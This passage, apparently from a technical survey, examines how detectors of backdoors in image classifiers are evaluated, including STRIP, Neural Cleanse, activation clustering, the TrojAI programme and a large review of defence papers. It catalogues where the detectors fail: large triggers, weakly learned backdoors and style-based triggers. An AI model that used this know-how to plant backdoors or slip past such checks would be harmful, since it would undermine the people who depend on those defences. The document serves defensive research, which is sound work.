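The *silhouette score* measures how well two clusters fit the data by comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other. A high score suggests two real groups.

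On MNIST with 10% poison, the clusters matched the poisoned and clean images almost perfectly. Clustering the raw pixels instead got only 58.6% of images right, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. Every digit class in this test contained poison, so the test could not measure false alarms on clean classes. The separation also depends on the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean images poorly separated in the network's features.

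### STRIP

A patch backdoor is useful to an attacker because the patch overrides everything else in the picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to test incoming images.

1. Take the incoming image and 100 clean images that the defender has set aside.
2. Blend the incoming image with each of the 100, like a double exposure.
3. Run the classifier on all the blends.
4. Measure how uncertain its answers are, and flag the image if they are unusually certain.

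A clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0 should confuse the classifier. An 8 with the trigger should come out as the target class every time, since the patch remains visible in each blend. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, averaged over the N blends:

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}\Big)$$

Here y is the probability the classifier gives to class i for blend n. A blend contributes 0 if the classifier gives one class a probability of 1, and 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two classes.

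Gao and colleagues explain the method by the variety of predicted classes across the blends, but their formula averages the uncertainty of each prediction. If a classifier gave 100 completely confident answers spread over ten digits, variety would be at its maximum and H would be zero. This difference could matter for a classifier that is overconfident on strange images, but it didn't in their experiments, because blending made the classifier unsure about clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97, while no image with the smaller of two triggers exceeded 0.00000001.

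To set the threshold, the defender runs the procedure on clean images only, fits a normal curve to their entropies, and chooses what share of clean images can be falsely flagged. For CIFAR-10 with that trigger, the clean entropies had a standard deviation of 0.30. Accepting false alarms on 1% of clean images puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the average, at about 0.28.

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each of several triggers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 or on traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of MNIST digits with a 3×3 square, although they write that the miss rate at this setting is always below 1%. For a false-alarm rate of 0.05% on MNIST, the normal curve gives a negative threshold, even though entropy cannot be negative.

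The test relies on a trigger that works on images of every class. If the backdoor works only on some source classes, blending in images from other classes can disrupt it. Gao and colleagues place such attacks outside the method's scope.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a trained model has a backdoor, using only the model and some clean images. Making a clean model classify every image as "cat" takes a large change to the images, but if the model has a patch backdoor targeting "cat", a change no bigger than the patch is enough. For each class, the method therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to that class, then looks for a class whose patch is suspiciously small.

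The search describes a patch by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all):

$$A(x)=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

For each class t, it then minimises

$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(f(A(x)),\,t\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is small when the classifier labels the patched images as t. The second term penalises large patches, because |m| is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the classifier still labels more than 99% of the patched images as t.

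Suppose that a ten-class model gives patches of these sizes:

22, 88, 92, 95, 98, 102, 105, 108, 112, 118

1. The median is 100, halfway between 98 and 102.
2. The distances from the median are 78, 12, 8, 5, 2, 2, 5, 8, 12 and 18.
3. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 8.
4. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 11.9. This factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal curve.
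5. The first class scores 78/11.9, or 6.6. The cut-off is 2, so the method flags the model and names the first class as the target.

The largest patch, at 118, scores only 1.5, and the method would ignore a high score for an unusually large patch anyway. Scores based on the ordinary standard deviation would work poorly here because the outlier inflates it. The first class would score 2.7, and with ten values no score could exceed 2.85, however small the patch.

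Wang and colleagues tested six infected models, which all scored above 3, and their clean originals, which all scored below 2. The scores separated the two groups perfectly, but the sample was small. Two of the infected models came from the same original, so there were only five clean models, and finding no false alarms among five models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

A detector can also correctly identify a model as infected while wrongly flagging many of its classes. In the infected face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the method flagged the true target and 23 uninfected classes. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless because repairing the extra classes reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But someone trying to identify the person the attacker meant to impersonate would have 24 candidates.

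The cut-off of 2 doesn't have a dependable error rate. If patch sizes followed a normal curve, about 2.3% of clean classes would cross it by chance. A clean ten-class model would then have roughly a one-in-five chance of being flagged, and a clean model with 1,283 classes would have about 29 false flags. The clean face model had none, so its patch sizes evidently don't follow a normal curve.

Comparing the sizes of recovered patches can fail when the trigger is large. On traffic sign images 32 pixels wide, the recovered patch for the target class was no longer unusually small once the attacker's square exceeded 14×14 pixels. A backdoor that works on only some source classes requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. For a classifier that distinguishes 1,283 people, that means 1.6 million searches.

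### Rates, precision and the area under the curve

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and most scores are ratios of the counts of these four outcomes. For poisoned images, the outcomes are as follows.

- The *true-positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean images that it flags.
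- *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are poisoned.
- *F1* combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

Gao and colleagues call the false-positive rate the "false rejection rate." Their "false acceptance rate" is the share of triggered images the detector misses, or one minus the true-positive rate.

Both rates change with the threshold. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues published silhouette scores that illustrate this for nine image classes, with a poisoned and a clean version of each.

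| Flag a class if its score is | Poisoned classes flagged (of 9) | Clean classes flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.08 | 9 | 5 |
| above 0.10 | 7 | 3 |
| above 0.12 | 7 | 0 |
| above 0.14 | 6 | 0 |

They recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The table shows that the choice of value within this range affects the results, and they could tell which values worked only because they knew which classes were poisoned.

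Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the *ROC curve*. The area under it is AUROC, the ranking score that Khaddaj and colleagues used. It equals the fraction of pairs of one poisoned and one clean class in which the poisoned class has the higher score, with ties counting half. Here the poisoned class scores higher in 73 of the 81 pairs and ties in two, so the area is 74/81, or 91%.

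The area under the curve doesn't depend on any one threshold, but it gives equal weight to parts of the curve that nobody would use. Suppose detector A finds half of the poisoned images before its first false alarm and ranks the rest no better than chance. Detector B ranks 5% of the clean images above all the poisoned ones and otherwise makes no mistakes. B has an area of 95% and A has 75%. On a training set with 49,500 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, A would find 250 poisoned images without flagging any clean ones, whereas B would flag 2,475 clean images before it found any poisoned ones. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends measuring the area only up to a false-positive rate that people could handle in practice.

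### When nearly all the images are clean

In a hypothetical example, a detector with a 95% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate screens 50,000 training images, 1% of which are poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Clean | 2,475 | 47,025 | 49,500 |
| Total | 2,950 | 47,050 | 50,000 |

Precision is 475/2,950, or 16%, so about five out of six flags are wrong. F1 is 28%. Accuracy, the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly, is 95%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.

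With a poisoned share π, the general formula is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

The same detector has a precision of 95% when half the test set is poisoned, 68% when 10% is poisoned, and 2% when 0.1% is poisoned. A precision or F1 score therefore means little without the poisoned share of the test set. With 1% of the test set poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% to reach 50% precision.

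Security researchers have called this problem the base-rate fallacy since Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to network intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that it still misleads people because the field has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate has to be. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against recall when one class is rare, since an ROC curve can look excellent while most flags are wrong. The precision-recall plot works only if the test set has a realistic share of poisoned images. *Dos and Don'ts* warns that precision is also misleading when the rare class is over-represented.

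How much false flags matter depends on the task. When cleaning a training set, losing 2,475 of 49,500 clean images is probably acceptable. The 25 poisoned images that remain are a bigger concern, because about 28 were enough for an ASR of 86.7% on Imagenette. If a service classifies a million images a day, ten of them with a trigger, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 50,000 clean images a day and correctly flag nine or ten triggered ones.

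The share of a scanner's alarms that are false also depends on the base rate of backdoored models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021) reports that existing scanners can produce hundreds of false positives on the thousands of models in three TrojAI rounds. A company that checks every model it downloads would probably encounter a far smaller proportion of backdoored models than a competition supplies, so a larger share of its alarms would be false.

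### Who sets the threshold

The four methods ask for different things from the person who sets the threshold.

| Method | What the defender sets | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Upper limit on poisoned images per class | A guess about the attacker |
| Activation Clustering | Limit on reclassification score, cluster size or silhouette score | Default values, a guess about the attacker, or trusted clean data |
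| STRIP | Acceptable false-positive rate | Clean held-out images |
| Neural Cleanse | Usually nothing, since the cut-off is 2 | Comparison between the model's own classes |

An evaluator, unlike a defender, can try every threshold on the labelled test set and report the best F1. This shows how well the scores could separate poisoned from clean images, but it overstates what a defender would achieve, so a paper should make clear whether its F1 was obtained this way. Spectral Signatures has a milder form of this problem, because a researcher who planted 250 images can supply exactly 250 as the limit.

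Calibrating on clean images requires no poisoned examples, but it fixes only the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate depends on a trigger that the defender hasn't seen. Even the false-positive rate holds only while new images resemble the calibration images. If a new camera lowered the average entropy of clean CIFAR-10 images from 0.97 to 0.67, with the same spread, the STRIP threshold of 0.28 would be only 1.3 standard deviations below the average, and the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 10%.

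The number of clean images matters too. Guo and colleagues assume that a defender has ten verified images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. One per cent of 100 is a single image, so a 1% threshold would depend either on that image or on the assumption of a normal distribution.

### Whether a recovered patch is the attacker's

Neural Cleanse also returns the patch it found. An evaluator who knows the real trigger can compare the two in several ways.

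*Overlap* is usually measured as intersection over union, the number of pixels that both patches cover divided by the number that at least one covers. If a recovered 4×4 patch is two pixels to the left of the real one, they share 8 of the 24 pixels they cover together, so the overlap is 33%.

*Similarity* is about how the trigger looks. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) measures it by the average difference between pixels, but omits this measure for an attack with no fixed pattern. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) checks whether the method identifies the right kind of object and the right colour, such as black sunglasses.

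The recovered patch's *own ASR* is the share of new images that the classifier assigns to the target class when the patch is added. In the face-recognition study, more recovered triggers worked than matched the attacker's trigger. One differed slightly in colour from the original and still succeeded 99.68% of the time.

A high ASR is weak evidence that a method has found the attacker's trigger. Neural Cleanse requires every patch to work on more than 99% of the images it searches with, so all ten patches in the ten-class example would pass, including the nine for classes that nobody attacked. Only the size of the patch for the attacked class is unusual.

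A patch that works may differ from the original for several reasons. The search penalises size, so it drops unnecessary pixels. The network may also have learned a looser rule than the attacker intended, which would allow the alternative triggers that *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* studies. And some patches work without any poisoning because they contain natural features of the target class. Liu's method tries to filter these out by treating a patch as natural if it relies on the same features that normally distinguish the two classes. On the TrojAI models, this removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false positives, but it also increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

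Wang and colleagues compared mask sizes for their six infected models. Four have backdoors from the BadNets attack, and the other two from an attack that designs its trigger around particular neurons.

| Model | Real trigger (pixels) | Recovered trigger (sum of mask values) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 |
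| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The paper describes the recovered PubFig trigger as slightly smaller than the original, but it is less than a third of the original's size. Even if all of it lay inside the real patch, the overlap would be only about 30%. In the last two models, the recovered trigger was in a different part of the image from the real one. All six recovered triggers had an attack success rate above 97.5%.

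These differences matter when someone uses the recovered trigger to repair the model. Wang and colleagues removed the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Square model, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer lowered the recovered trigger's ASR to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have concluded that the repair had mostly worked. Retraining the model on images with the recovered trigger and correct labels lowered the original trigger's ASR to 3.7%.

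This kind of search cannot find some triggers. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels, so they fail on triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. For models with such triggers, the search still returns a patch for every class, but the evaluator has no real patch to compare it with.

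## How well detectors hold up across models and attacks

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six infected models and five clean ones. Measuring how well a detector works on other people's models requires hundreds of clean and poisoned models that the detector's designers have never seen. The TrojAI programme, started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, built such a collection. Its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Five rounds on detecting backdoors in image classifiers used 6,479 of these models.

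### How TrojAI made and withheld its models

A TrojAI detector received a trained model and had to judge whether it had a backdoor, without seeing the training data. In the early rounds, the test team made the image classifiers roughly as follows.

1. They built each training image by pasting an object, such as a traffic sign, onto a background photograph, such as a street scene.
2. For a poisoned model, they added a trigger to some of the images, either on the object or in the background, and changed the labels. The usual patch was a coloured polygon.
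3. For many models, they also put the trigger on images of other classes and left those labels correct, so that the backdoor would work on one source class only.
4. They trained each network from scratch with its own seed.
5. They left out models that weren't accurate enough.

Some models had up to four triggers. Some triggers worked only in a certain position or colour, and others were colour filters over the whole image, which the team called Instagram triggers.

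The TrojAI models had to be accurate because a detector may flag a clean network as backdoored if it is badly trained and keeps mistaking one class for another. The team also trained the models to resist specially designed patches, which can fool networks that have no backdoor. False positives were still a major problem, and the competing teams had to build filters to remove them. The TrojAI scores therefore apply to fairly accurate, fairly robust models, and a detector may raise more false alarms on a carelessly trained one.

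| Image-classification round | Public models | Withheld test models | Withheld holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |

Teams developed their detectors on the public models and submitted the software, which ran on NIST's machines without network access. They could submit about twice a day and saw their test score each time, so a team could gradually tune its detector to the test models without seeing them. The holdout models were a check for this tuning. In the February 2021 round, detectors often did better on the public models than on the withheld ones because teams had overfitted to the public data. Detectors did not do noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, so there was no clear sign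 of overfitting to the test.

### Two ways to score a detector's confidence

Each detector returned a probability that the model had a backdoor. At first, the main score was cross-entropy, which for one model is

$$-\ln q$$

where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. The score is the average over all the models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the organisers set the target for the early rounds at half of that, 0.345.

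Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that assigns 99.9% probability to each of its answers and gets 95 out of 100 models right scores about 0.35. A detector that gets all 100 right but assigns only 71% probability to each answer scores about the same. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' probabilities and learned to avoid values close to 0 or 1. The programme later switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

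### Detectors from one round on models from another

Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on the models from all three. Most of the detectors that did well in their own round did worse in the others. The best August detectors carried over slightly to the December models. One team's December detectors also worked on the August models, but none of them worked well on the February models. By February, the team had detectors that did well on the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme.

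All three rounds used synthetic images from the same team, so this was a mild test of generalisation. Many of these detectors were trained on about a thousand labelled models similar to those they were meant to be tested on. Someone who downloads a single classifier from the internet has no such training set, and will probably get results closer to those of detectors tested on a round they weren't trained for.

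### Which triggers and architectures gave trouble

To find out what made a model hard to judge, Reese and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each detector. Each tree used a model's settings, such as its architecture, number of classes and type of trigger, to predict whether the detector would be right about that model. The researchers then calculated how much each setting contributed to the tree's predictions. They included only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUROC of at least 0.85, so the results describe the better entries.

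In February 2021, 14 detectors from two teams qualified, with average AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91. Their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point with model architecture, but by 8.4 points with the share of training images that contained the trigger. The direction of the second effect is unclear, because the detailed discussion describes models with more triggered images as harder to judge, while the summary of the same round lists models with fewer as harder.

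In September 2022, 96 detectors from six teams qualified, with an average AUROC of 0.92. Detection accuracy was more than 20% lower on poisoned models without an Instagram trigger (a filter over the whole image). Filters were therefore easier to detect than local triggers such as polygon patches, so the average for the round probably overstates how well these detectors find patch backdoors.

Architecture mattered more this time, at least for some teams. These are the three with the largest differences.

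| Team | MobileNet v2 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI-2 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 83.1 |
| Perspecta-IUB | 67.2 | 95.1 | 77.4 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 83.8 | 83.3 | 75.7 |

Reese and colleagues conclude that newer architectures such as the transformer are harder to check for backdoors than ResNet-50. The transformer was harder than ResNet-50 for all three teams, but MobileNet v2, a small convolutional network, was even harder for two of them.

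The published margins of error are too narrow. Perspecta-IUB's 67.2% has a margin of 2.7 points, which would be right if its 1,152 answers (16 detectors times 72 models) were independent. But the detectors came from one team and judged the same models. If they all made the same mistakes, the margin would be about 11 points. Chance would still be unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between MobileNet and ResNet, but it could explain ICSI-2's five-point gap between ResNet and the transformer.

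Detectors were also less accurate on models with fewer than 15 classes (76%) than on the others (87%). One possible reason is that a network with an easy task has more spare capacity, so a backdoor changes its weights less noticeably. Reese and colleagues make this argument about weight analysis in general. Another possible reason is that methods like Neural Cleanse compare a model's classes with one another, and a model with few classes gives them less to compare.

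Less accurate models were harder to judge in the 2021 round, but more accurate ones were harder in 2022. The detectors, architectures and triggers had all changed in between, and the older detectors couldn't load the newer models, so nobody could compare the two rounds directly. The decision trees matched the detectors' results with F1 scores of 95% and 97%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a tree with no depth limit can memorise a few hundred models. The 2021 analysis also covered about 300 models out of roughly 900 million possible combinations of settings.

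Reese and colleagues conclude that *weight analysis*, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar reference models. *Trigger inversion*, which searches for a trigger and is also used in Neural Cleanse, needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. They also found that moving a detector to another kind of task, such as from images to text, took substantial new work. Clean models also develop weaknesses that act like triggers, which is one reason false positives are hard to eliminate.

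### What 183 defence papers tested

TrojAI gave every team the same models, but researchers who publish a defence choose their own. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad and colleagues, November 2025) examined those choices in 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences.

Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the review's conclusion, this first figure becomes 73% tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a much stronger claim that fits poorly with the review's finding that most defences used three datasets. Most tests used simple, visible patches, which seriously limits general claims about backdoor defences but also means that the evidence is best for patch triggers.

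Most of the papers didn't discuss what a defence does to a model that has no backdoor. About 48% of the papers at AI conferences and about 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy.

### The patch attack in 3,000 experiments

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four architectures, five attacks and 16 defences. The paper's list of contributions gives 15 defences, but the abstract's figure of 16 is correct because two methods, I-BAU and BAN, share one of the 15 rows in the table of defences. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and some runs used no poisoned data. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each.

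The networks learned the BadNets patch backdoor, which matters for judging the defences. These are their average attack success rates (ASRs) without any defence.

| Network | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-1K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 100 | 99.3 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 79.7 |
| VGG-19 | 100 | 98.0 | 83.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 100 | 98.9 | 79.9 |

On CIFAR-100, two defences, NAD and PDB, cut the patch's ASR to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between about 60% and 70%. NAD retrains the network to imitate a cleaned copy of itself, and PDB plants a harmless backdoor during training. Incompatibility clustering, which filters the training data, left the ASR at 93.8%.

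The results were almost the reverse on ImageNet-1K. NAD ruined the classifier, and PDB didn't finish within ten hours. Only Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, worked. It lowered the ASR to at most 0.7%, with clean accuracy of about 71%. On CIFAR-100, however, networks trained with Metasift classified only about 12% of clean images correctly.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates some of them. The failures show what happens when someone downloads the code and runs it unchanged, as many people would. A method that failed on a dataset might still work there with different settings.

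Abad and colleagues measure how much a defence depends on the dataset by averaging the distance between the attack success rate (ASR) under that defence on each dataset and the mean ASR over all of them. A low score means that the ASR varies little between datasets, but it can still be high on all of them. Without any defence, the patch's ASRs on ResNet-18 are 99.9%, 97.4% and 79.7%, which gives a score of only 8.4 points, so a defence that did nothing would look fairly consistent.

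They also repeated one patch experiment ten times for each defence, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of them, so measuring ASR from a single run after a defence is as unreliable as measuring it from a single run of an attack.

A smaller test covered Neural Cleanse and two newer methods, Unicorn and BAN, all of which judge whole models. Across architectures, they detected models with a successful BadNets backdoor but missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The test used ten models, all poisoned. A detector that flags all ten could still have a long-run detection rate as low as 74%, and a program that flagged every model would get a perfect score.

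### Models with no backdoor

The runs with a poisoning rate of zero show how much defences reduce accuracy when there is no backdoor to find. On CIFAR-100, the four undefended networks had an average clean accuracy of 79.9%. Spectral Signatures lowered it to 69.1%. The method removes suspicious images from every class, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Scale-Up, which screens incoming images, lowered it to 62.4%. If rejected images count as errors, Scale-Up wrongly rejected more than a fifth of the images that the networks would otherwise have classified correctly. These averages leave out failed runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

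On ImageNet-1K, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 50% after NAD and 62.5% after Reback, a defence that acts during training, even though the data contained no poison. Clean accuracy in both cases was 0.1%, which is what a classifier gets if it gives the same answer to every image from 1,000 equally large classes. The ASR of such a classifier is 100% if that answer is the target class and zero otherwise, so an average of 62.5% would fit five out of eight networks always answering with the target class. Without the accuracy figures, a reader might think that the defence had failed to remove a backdoor.

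TrojAI's score for repair methods handles this better. Reese and colleagues define it as

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

and set the first factor to 1 for models without a backdoor. A repair that lowers a clean model's accuracy from 80% to 60% then scores 0.75, so the damage counts. The score is less useful for weak backdoors. If ASR falls from 2% to 1%, the first factor is 0.5, although the change may be no more than noise.

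### When the detector misses a backdoor that was barely learned

A detector can miss a poisoned model because the backdoor is well hidden or because the model hardly learned it. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator trains 100 models with each of two attacks and runs the same detector on all of them.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Models with ASR above 90%, flagged | 81 of 90 | 36 of 40 |
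| Models with ASR no higher than the clean control's, flagged | 1 of 10 | 6 of 60 |
| All poisoned models, flagged | 82 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The detector flags 90% of the strong backdoors and 10% of the failed ones with either attack. Attack B seems much harder to detect in the last row only because the network learns its backdoor less often. If the detector also flags 10% of clean models, its flags on the failed backdoors are its usual false alarms.

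In Abad and colleagues' experiments, the detectors found few of the MNIST models poisoned with Narcissus or another attack called AdvDoor. On MNIST, Narcissus had an ASR below 0.2% and AdvDoor had one below 6%, so there was little or nothing to find, as the review points out.

A detection rate should be reported with the attack success rate (ASR) of the poisoned models it was measured on. The simplest way is to group those models by ASR, such as below 10%, 10% to 50%, 50% to 90% and above 90%, and to give the number of models and the share flagged in each group, along with the false-positive rate on clean control models. Leaving out the models with low ASR would hide how the detector performs on partly learned backdoors, which are probably the hardest to detect.

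*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* offers small but clean evidence that weaker backdoors are harder to detect. The researchers trained WaNet five times, changing only the seed, and measured how strongly the trigger showed up in the network's channels. They multiplied how much more a channel reacts to the trigger than in a clean model by how much that channel can influence the output. The result was between 8.9 and 9.6 in the runs with a strong backdoor, but 5.5 and 6.6 in the two weaker ones. Since the attack was the same each time, the smaller traces came from weaker learning rather than better hiding. Spectral Signatures also missed more poisoned training images when the backdoor was weaker. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, report more generally that detection signals weaken when ASR is low.

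TrojAI's results are inconclusive. In the February 2021 round, detectors had more trouble with models that were less accurate on poisoned test data. If "accurate" there means giving the attacker's label, then backdoors were harder to detect in models that had learned the trigger less well. But in the September 2022 round the relationship was reversed, and the accuracy requirement had probably already removed many models that barely learned their trigger.

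### Separating the two statistically

The same study of footprints also tried to adjust for ASR statistically. The researchers applied ten defences to the attacks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and tested whether attacks that leave small traces also do better against them. They used 16 measures of traces in the image, the network's internal features and its weights.

1. For each poisoned model, they recorded a trace measure and the result of a defence, such as a detector's F1 or the ASR after repair.
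2. They predicted both numbers from the dataset and from the ASR before the defence.
3. They subtracted the predictions, which left the part of each number that dataset and ASR don't explain.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the two leftovers.

For example, suppose a model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%, and its traces are small but typical for that ASR. Its residual after accounting for ASR is then close to zero, so the model no longer counts as evidence that small traces help an attack.

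After this correction, the associations mostly matched how each defence works. Defences that reconstruct a trigger were most closely associated with traces in the image, detectors of poisoned samples with traces in the features, and repair methods with traces in the weights. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

The correction is sensible but rough because it assumes the effect of ASR is linear. A detector may instead detect no backdoors up to an ASR of 50% and nearly all of them above 80%, which would leave some of the confounding in place. The study also has little data, with 19 configurations per dataset, so at most 38 here, from only ten attacks. Sixteen measures and ten defences give 160 correlations, of which about eight would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance alone, so the overall pattern is more believable than any single correlation. Reporting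 detection within ASR bands needs no assumption about the shape of the effect, but it needs many more models.

### What a negative result is worth

Detectors work against an ordinary patch that the network has learned well. The patch leaves large traces in the features and weights, as *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* also found, and several methods with different designs detect them. The best team in TrojAI's September 2022 round had an average AUROC of 0.96 on models it had never seen.

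A negative result can therefore be informative. Suppose that 10% of the models from some source have a patch backdoor, and that a detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models. If it doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 0.95}\approx 1.2\%$$

This calculation is reliable only if the 90% detection rate was measured on models and triggers like the ones in question. At the 42% detection rate for attack B above, the chance would fall only to about 6%.

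Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering of incoming images and monitoring after deployment. They also suggest running a quick check first and a slower one only on the models it flags. If a quick weight analysis finds 90% of poisoned models with 10% false positives, a slow trigger search finds 90% with 5%, and their errors are independent, then using them in sequence would find 81% of poisoned models and wrongly flag 0.5% of clean ones.

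| Rule | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search alone | 90% | 5% |
| Flag a model if both checks do | 81% | 0.5% |
| Flag a model if either check does | 99% | 14.5% |

If 1% of the models are poisoned, the trigger search alone has a precision of 15%. Requiring both checks to flag a model raises precision to 62%, and the slow search then has to run on only about a tenth of the models. If a missed backdoor would be very harmful, it is better to flag a model when either check flags it, but then both checks have to run on nearly every model.

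This calculation assumes that the two checks miss backdoors independently, which may not be true. If both depend on a strong response to the patch, they will tend to miss the same weakly learned backdoors, and the 99% will be too high. A second check helps more when it uses different evidence, such as the training images or records of who supplied them.
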